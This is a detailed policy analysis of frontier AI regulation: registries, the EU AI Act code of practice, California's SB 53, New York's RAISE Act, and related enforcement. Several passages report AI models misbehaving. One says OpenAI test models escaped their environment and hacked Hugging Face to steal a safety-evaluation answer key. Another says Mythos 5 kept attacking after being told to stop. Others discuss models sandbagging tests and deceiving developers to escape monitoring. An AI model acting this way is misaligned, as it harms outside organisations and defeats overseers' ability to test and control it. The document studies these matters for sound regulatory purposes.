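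The case for a frontier AI registry starts with registries in other industries. American food producers must register their facilities, giving a name, an address and the types of food they handle. The EU's chemicals regulation goes much further by requiring anyone who makes or imports over a tonne of a substance a year to submit safety and toxicological data. The American register of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens lists who has access to the pathogens, and inspectors verify the entries. Governments had nothing comparable for frontier AI, even though registration is often the first step towards holding anyone legally responsible.

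An entry would contain eleven kinds of information:

- the developer's basic details
- whether the model is open-source
- its size
- the computing power used to train it
- the amount, type and source of its training data
- a broad description of its architecture
- the hardware
- the security measures
- the methods and results of any evaluations or benchmarks
- the model's functions
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

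McKernon and colleagues call this design minimal, which describes the work involved better than the amount of information. Developers would report little beyond what they already know, but they would already consider several of these items, such as the sources of their training data, commercially sensitive. The registry would set no safety standards, and the government would grant no licences. Developers would review their entries twice a year, and for a family of related models they would keep full information only on the most capable model in each measurable respect.

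Starting with a short entry keeps costs low, so smaller developers can comply and the industry has less reason to fight the law. It also lets governments learn who is building what before they decide which rules they need. McKernon and colleagues would argue that a registry is useful even if it sets no standards and so cannot itself make a model safer, because regulators cannot enforce later rules if they do not know which models exist, and a registry makes those rules easier to write.

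Under the minimal design, a developer must report the red-teaming evaluations it has conducted but need not conduct any. It must therefore disclose any jailbreaks it finds, but can truthfully write "none" if it never looked for them. The regulator can still use blank fields to identify which developers to question, which it could not do without a registry.

The rule for model families is less suitable because the most capable model in a family does not always have the weakest safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are equally capable, but a red team would get different results from them. A registry of red-team results would need an entry for each combination of model and safeguards.

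Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. Businesses could use only registered frontier models and would have to verify registration, so an unregistered developer would lose sales without a trial. Fines based on annual turnover would be a secondary measure. Registration would have much of the force of a licence, but a developer would only have to complete its registry entry, and officials could not block a model for seeming dangerous.

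No government appears to have adopted the whole design, but parts of it exist in law. The EU requires notification of the most advanced models and can fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, New York will register large developers, and China operates a filing system for AI services. These laws are not evidence that the proposal influenced legislators. The EU AI Act had entered into force a month before the proposal appeared.

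### A page of system cards and a regulator's archive

A web page that links to major developers' published system cards can be useful, but it is not a registry, even if a volunteer updates it weekly. The cards follow different formats, and no rule determines when one should appear. If a card is missing, the developer may not have written one, or the volunteer may not have added it yet.

Suppose the volunteer enters each card into a table with the eight fields of a red-teaming disclosure, marks missing information as "not disclosed", and promises to add every new model from twenty named companies within a week of release. The table would be a registry even though the volunteer does the filing, because the definition does not require the developer to take part. Editors of incident databases work in much the same way from news reports. The entries would be no more reliable than the cards, but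 a company would find it hard to explain a column of "not disclosed" under "duration".

A regulator's confidential archive can also be a registry, because the definition requires a standing rule for filing but not public access. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office can request documents and obtain access to models. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers go into a folder for each company, they are case files rather than a registry, because the Office chose whom to ask and when. A missing document shows only that the Office has not asked for it.

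The Model Reports that signatories of the code of practice give to the AI Office are closer to a registry, because providers file them under a general rule rather than in response to individual requests. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires that what providers submit under their systemic-risk duties be kept confidential. Officials could compare every signatory's red-team results and notice, for example, that one had tested for two days and another for two months, but customers could not do so unless the Office published at least the names of those who had filed and the dates.

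## The EU code of practice and the duties behind it

Model Reports come from the code of practice, which companies can choose whether to sign. The AI Act does not mention these reports, and the AI Office would receive far less documentation under the Act alone.

### What the Act requires by itself

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware that holds them. Evaluation includes adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a company that red-teams its model only for rude language fails the duty. Evaluation must also follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which suits benchmarks better than red teaming because red teaming still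 lacks an agreed definition.

The article sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts, and it does not require outside testers. It requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days.

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep a technical file, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. For a model with systemic risk, the file must describe the evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe in detail how the provider arranged internal or external adversarial testing. The provider must keep the file up to date and give it to the AI Office "upon request", according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Under the Act alone, the Office would therefore not receive red-teaming results unless it asked for them. Open-source developers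 are exempt from keeping this file unless their model has systemic risk.

### The framework a signatory must write

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (available from the Future of Life Institute), deals with systemic risk. It has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, and appendices that contain most of the detail on testing.

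Under the first commitment, a signatory writes a safety framework. Much of the content, such as risk tiers and the safeguards for each, is familiar from the voluntary frameworks, but Measure 1.1 adds some less common items. The company must set trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as a certain amount of training compute. It must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead.

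The code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the current model has not reached. Anthropic's voluntary policy fits the measurability requirement poorly because it sets no test score for its biological threshold and relies on staff to weigh the results. The code allows estimates of risk to be less precise, such as "moderate" or "critical".

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, the signatory must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has complied, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Leaving out a lapse would itself breach the code. One such lapse would be the round of tests that Anthropic admitted finishing three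 days late in 2024.

Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code, although the AI Safety Index found that all three had weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. They have therefore formally accepted a condition close to those earlier pledges. However, each company chooses the risk tiers that define what is acceptable, so it largely determines how strict the condition is.

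### Red teaming in the Model Report

A signatory describes its tests in a Model Report for each model, or in a joint report when one model's assessment cannot be understood without another's. The table compares the requirements with the eight fields of a full red-teaming disclosure.

| Field | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| Tester | The internal and external teams' resources, and the reasons for choosing the external evaluators |
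| Version | Every version on the market or about to reach it, and how their safeguards and risks differ |
| Access and safeguards | The access each team had, and the risk with safeguards compared with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities |
| Duration | The time given to testers, as one of their resources |
| Methods | How the tests ran, what tasks they included, how testers scored them and how they drew out the model's abilities |
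| Successes | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with samples |
| Fixes | All safety mitigations, and how they hold up under attack |
| Still open | The limits of the mitigations, and the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold |

This is far more information than the summary of Anthropic's September system card included about its cyber safeguards. The main omission is the number of attempts, which the code does not expressly require.

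Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its outputs, the chance that five random samples include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^5

If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of its outputs, an official who checks five samples has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour, and would need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance. Even at 12 per cent, the rate at which Mythos 5 continued its attack after AISI told it not to, an official checking five samples would miss the behaviour more than half the time.

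Five samples are more useful for checking the test itself. They may show that the questions were trivial, or that the scoring program counted polite refusals as failures. For rarer behaviour, the code also requires the company to attach any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it was not in the random sample, and allows the Office to ask for a larger random sample.

Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publication. A signatory that used no external evaluators must justify this. External evaluators may also describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder for a signatory to present a brief test of a restricted model as a thorough outside review.

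### How hard the testers must try

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests. Testers have to draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. For example, if criminals would connect a model to hacking tools and let it run for a week, testing it for an afternoon in a plain chat window is not adequate. Testers must also use techniques that reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly on the tests.

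The more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it has to test them. A developer that releases a dangerous model because its classifiers block misuse has to attack those classifiers with methods such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Lighter tests are enough for a model that could do little harm without safeguards. This is a sensible way to allocate effort. It would require more jailbreak testing for Fable 5.2, whose release depends on strong safeguards, than for a small translation model.

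The appendix describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. This period covers designing, debugging and analysing the tests as well as running them. The figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a company that allows six days does not automatically break the code, but it should expect to explain why it allowed less time.

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A small, cheap model could qualify if the largest model in its family has been through the full process. So could a model no more dangerous than one released before July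 2025, if the company knows the older model well and has no reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations combine expertise in biological weapons with experience of testing AI and good information security, so companies may need this exception often. It could also encourage companies to search half-heartedly, although they have to explain in their Model Reports why they could not appoint an evaluator.

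External testing continues after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

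### From the test to the filing

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday 1 June 2027 and leaves everything as late as the code allows. Ignoring public holidays, its calendar would look like this:

- 6 April: it opens a public call for external evaluators.
- 4 May: the call closes and 20 business days of testing begin.
- 18 May: it confirms its framework.
- 25 May: the AI Office receives the framework.
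- 1 June: the model goes on sale and the Model Report is due.
- 22 June: the full report is due if the company has used the extension.

The schedule leaves no time to repair anything the testers find, so a careful company would start earlier. The extension in Measure 7.7 lasts 15 business days and is open to companies that the Office considers to be acting in good faith and that submit an interim report without delay. The report gives the company's reasons for proceeding but need not include the detailed test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees its red-team results.

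No step in this calendar requires the Office's approval. Even if officials read the report on the day of release and find it unconvincing, the model is already on the market. After release, a signatory must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must also finish an update before releasing any deliberate change that undermines its case for safety.

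The public may see very little of this. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory need not publish anything for a similarly safe or safer model. A published summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The code does not specify when publication is "necessary", so the company makes the first judgement. A developer could send the AI Office 300 pages, publish nothing, and plausibly argue that it had complied.

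### Incident deadlines and the Hugging Face breach

For serious incidents, the code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
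- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The root cause analysis can follow later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A near miss does not require an incident report, but it can require the company to revise its Model Report.

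The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which involved an OpenAI model, was an early test of these rules. A serious cybersecurity breach falls under the five-day deadline, and the code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Critics complained that EU officials had learned of it from a blog post.

Both accounts can be true. Fortune reported that OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened. If the company realized then that its model was involved, it could have reported the breach twelve days after the hack and still met the deadline. A blog post published before that report would have reached Brussels first, even though the report was on time.

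To judge whether OpenAI was late, an outsider would need to know when it became aware of its model's role and when its report arrived. The report is confidential. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably notified the EU, but it is unclear whether it did so within five days. A company that meets the deadline may therefore be unable to prove it to the public without publishing its correspondence.

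### What a signature changes in law

A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply with or without a signature. The Commission judges whether companies outside the code have adequate alternative means of compliance.

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act allow providers to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance", but reserve the "presumption of conformity" for European harmonised standards. Under this presumption, regulators assume that a company which follows the standard complies with the Act. CSET (2025) described the presumption as the code's main attraction, which overstates the code's legal effect. The EU's legislators confirmed this when they amended the Act in July 2026, stating in recital 41 of the amending law that the codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

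The distinction matters in a dispute. Suppose a company has red-teamed its model for 20 business days, as the code suggests, but overlooked a well-known kind of attack. If it had followed a harmonised standard covering adversarial testing, the Commission would have to presume that it had complied and prove otherwise. Following the code gives the company good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can weigh this against the missed attack without having to overturn a presumption.

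CSET was right about the incentive to sign, though. The European Commission says in its guidance on signing that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code, and that signatories benefit from increased trust. Companies that don't sign have to report their measures and explain why these are sufficient, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares the measures with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

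The gap analysis makes the code a benchmark even for companies that have rejected it. A non-signatory that tests for five days has not broken a commitment, but it will probably have to explain why five days are enough when the code suggests 20.

The Commission fines signatories for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code alone. However, failure to follow the code is evidence of a breach, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

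### Two routes to a stronger legal effect

Until July 2026, the Commission could have approved the code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. The AI Act did not specify what effect this would have. On the strictest reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign.

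The Commission never used this power and no longer has it. The amending law replaced the relevant paragraph of Article 56 on 27 July 2026, on the ground that codes with such limited effect did not need formal approval. Some guides are out of date on this point, including *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a page on the Portuguese government's digital portal. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already found this code adequate in August 2025.

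Under Article 56(9), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the Commission may also adopt binding "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Signatories therefore have a reason to make the code work, because companies could face stricter obligations if it failed badly enough.

A harmonised standard would change providers' legal position more than any new version of the code. European standards bodies would write it at the Commission's request. Companies that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity with the obligations it covered, and under the Act, providers can rely on the code only until such a standard is published. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards without undue delay, but only for high-risk systems.

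A standard for red teaming would also be difficult to write, because it would have to define adequate testing while attacks change every few months. If it described the tests too exactly, a company could gain the presumption of conformity by testing only against outdated attacks.

### OpenAI, xAI and Meta compared

By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Many signatories are small companies that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter affects.

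Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. The table compares their positions for models that fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| Legal duty to test adversarially | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it can show that its testing is adequate | By following the code | By following the code | By other adequate means |
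| How it can show that its general documentation and copyright policy are adequate | By following the code | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |
| What the AI Office receives without asking | Framework and Model Reports | Framework and Model Reports | Meta's account of its own measures |

xAI is in almost the same position as OpenAI on red teaming. One difference is that xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, which is the code's way of showing that the technical file under Article 53 is complete. That file must include the testing process and results, but xAI can probably reuse most of its Model Report for it.

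Meta did not sign the code, so it can design its own testing programme, which could be better than the code's and satisfy the Commission. But Meta has to show that its programme is adequate, and it would learn only afterwards whether the Commission agreed. Outsiders cannot infer from the missing signature that Meta tests less than the signatories do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a company to take specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

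Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Commission's 24 August requests for information in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

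Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. That would fit the promise of lighter treatment for signatories, but it does not prove that signing spared any company a request, since a company can talk to the Commission without signing.

Her description also does not mention red-team results. The question about evaluators' access is still useful, because a regulator that knows outside evaluators had little access will be more cautious about results that show no problems. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company then risks a fine just for not answering.

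Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says he found the supervision very cooperative before August. In its requests, by his account, the Office assumed that companies had already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

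In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for a whistleblower channel in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They praised the specialists already there but warned that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended following the example of AISI, which had recruited from the leading companies with higher pay and faster hiring.

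The workload strengthens their case. Anthropic alone released three versions of its most capable model between June and November 2026, and each could require a new or updated Model Report. Officials have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, which takes much longer than checking that every section is filled in. With too few specialists, the AI Office would collect the reports but have little idea which were wrong.

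### Too much for companies, too little for the public

When the code appeared, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that companies had complained that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. CSET judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time, even though many of its elements have counterparts in companies' own frameworks. A developer that releases a new model every two months could spend much of the year testing and reporting.

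The drafters tried to limit the burden. Companies can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, do less for similarly safe models, and leave out some detail if they are small. The drafters also wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, all of which can afford a large training run. But they conceded part of the complaint in their own statement. Because the threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed, they expected it to capture hundreds of models within a few years, including many no longer near the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it. That would remove much unnecessary work without weakening the tests for the most dangerous models.

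Meta cited legal uncertainty as a reason for not signing and argued that the code went beyond the Act. The concern about uncertainty has some merit. The code requires many tests to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Once every company adopts a method, it becomes best practice and the standard rises. The European Commission's guidelines on the general-purpose rules are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

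A company that refuses to sign still faces this uncertainty, because it has the same open-ended duties under Article 55 and less guidance on how to meet them. The Commission also promised not to treat a new signatory as having broken its commitments merely because it needed time to implement them all. A more exact code would be easier to follow, but it would become outdated quickly, and a company could satisfy it without looking for new kinds of attack.

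Critics outside the industry worry that the code is too weak. CSET objects that the limited duty to publish significantly reduces public scrutiny. A mistake that the AI Office misses may then go unnoticed.

Confidentiality keeps dangerous details from attackers and gives a company less reason to leave out embarrassing results. Article 78, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the Office to protect trade secrets and delete data it no longer needs. These are reasons to withhold particular details, but they do not explain why a company should be able to withhold the number of days it tested or the name of its external evaluator.

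The other complaint is that companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET accepts that people differ in how much risk they tolerate, but replies that signatories must define their risk tiers in advance and so cannot adjust them to suit a release. This is a little too generous, because Measure 1.3 lets a company update its framework and does not forbid raising a threshold shortly before a launch. The company would have to record how and why it made the change, and the AI Office would receive the new version within five business days. Officials could then challenge the change as inconsistent with Article 55, but this deterrent is much weaker if the company thinks they are too busy to read the changelog.

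## How American law turns a developer's own statements into duties

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and penalize them for departing from it, so much of what a developer must do depends on how it words its own framework. Neither state has a counterpart to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the most advanced models to test them.

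Suppose company A promises that outside experts will red-team every new model for 20 business days, while company B promises "appropriate assessments" before release. If both do the same 15 days of testing, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Leaving the details to companies keeps the rules from becoming outdated quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

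### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its stricter duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue.

Under SB 53, a smaller developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up that hid an incident would break the law without risking that penalty.

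A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
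- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that all this happens
- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

All ten concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A framework therefore need not cover fraud by ordinary users or bad medical advice.

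The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a company follow a revised framework for up to a month before the public can see it.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

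The state also receives information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports stay confidential, but from January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

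Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most one million dollars per violation. For a company with 500 million dollars in revenue, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, whereas the EU's limit of 3 per cent would be 15 million. For a company with 50 billion dollars in revenue, the Californian maximum is 0.002 per cent. Fines for several violations would add up. A single fine is too small to change a leading developer's plans, though the publicity might change them.

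Employees will know whether a company tested for the 20 days it promised, but outsiders rarely will. Kodama and Chen explain that California protects any employee in the state who reports reasonable evidence that the employer broke its published framework. This protection may help enforcement more than the fines do, because SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a model.

### Red teaming only if the developer promises it

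SB 53 never mentions red teaming. It requires a developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and a developer that uses only benchmarks could say so. If a developer promises red teaming in its framework, however, it must carry out that testing and summarise the results at release. The summary need not include the number of attempts, the time spent or the safeguards in place.

Legislators considered going further. They added compulsory third-party evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS. New York dropped a similar requirement, but Illinois kept one in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. CSIS calls the requirement both evaluation and auditing. An outside evaluator would have to test the model, whereas an auditor might only check whether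 the developer had followed its own plan. Requiring evaluation would put Illinois at the fifth step of the scale from promise to permission, the duty to test.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's. The table shows where the final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs.

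| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | "Describes how" the developer approaches ten topics | "Describes in detail how" it handles the same ten |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from the developer's determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on another schedule the state office accepts |
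| Filing before operating | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns facts that point strongly to a critical safety incident. New York's reporting deadline would be Thursday 4 March, even if the company is still investigating. California's would be 16 March if the company also counts as having discovered the incident on 1 March, but it might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

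Lawyers disagree about whether New York requires more detailed frameworks than California. Kodama and Chen think it does, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' requirements as identical. The required topics are the same, but New York's legislators added "in detail" to a text they otherwise copied almost word for word, and a court would probably give those words some effect. How much effect they have may depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the act.

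Large developers must file their disclosure statements with this office and pay a share of its costs. A statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. Without a current statement, the company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

The statement contains nothing about a model's safety, and the act gives the office no power to reject a company because its models are dangerous, so filing only resembles permission before release, the sixth and strictest step of the scale. A company that files late faces a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day, on top of any other liability. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, which makes it a registry of developers with no red-team results. The act also allows the office to consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks.

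### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

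The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework requires extra safeguards for such models to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute measures and its experts' opinion.

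The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI legislation, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

SB 53 gives limited guidance on this question. It excuses misleading statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not violations of the framework itself. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, which favours the watchdog, though that rule does not automatically extend to OpenAI's document. If the explanation in the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the revised version and its reasons for the change.

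The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case is still the best illustration of the design's weakness, because OpenAI based its defence on an unclear sentence it had written itself.

### A hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A letter from several state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), describes a several-day intrusion meant to steal the answer key to the agent's safety evaluation. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions in the attack.

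California's position was that the hack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
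- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A data breach at a software company hardly fits the first three definitions. A lawyer could argue that it fits the fourth, since the agents broke out of their test environment, but would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had risen. The EU code of practice, by contrast, lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, and OpenAI notified the EU of this one. New York's faster deadline would have made no difference, because the RAISE Act uses the same four definitions.

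Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing of some models before release, a fifth-step duty. OpenAI opposed that bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

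Under SB 53, OpenAI can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework whether or not the hack met the reporting threshold. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

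California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* describes the claims as alleging unfair and unlawful business practices, the terms used in California's general unfair competition law. A claim under that law can rely on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could matter without being the main basis of the suit. OpenAI disputes the allegations and says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

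No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. California's largest case against an AI developer so far seems to rest at least partly on older law.

### Will developers promise less?

SB 53 gives a developer's lawyer a reason to replace "20 business days" with "adequate time". Promising less does not hurt the company in court, and the company can still test for 20 days. If every developer made this kind of change, the law would make frameworks less informative than they were before anyone could enforce them.

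The act's list of minimum contents, which defenders of the design can cite, prevents a company from omitting a topic such as its use of outside assessors. The list does less to prevent vagueness. A company could write that it uses outside assessors "where appropriate", which would cover the topic but commit it to almost nothing.

The ban on false statements is more useful. A large developer may not materially mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework. If its framework is vague but its chief executive tells reporters that outsiders red-team every model for a month, the company has made a specific claim that the attorney general can check. A company that wanted to avoid making such claims would have to be vague everywhere, including in its marketing, and could lose customers as a result.

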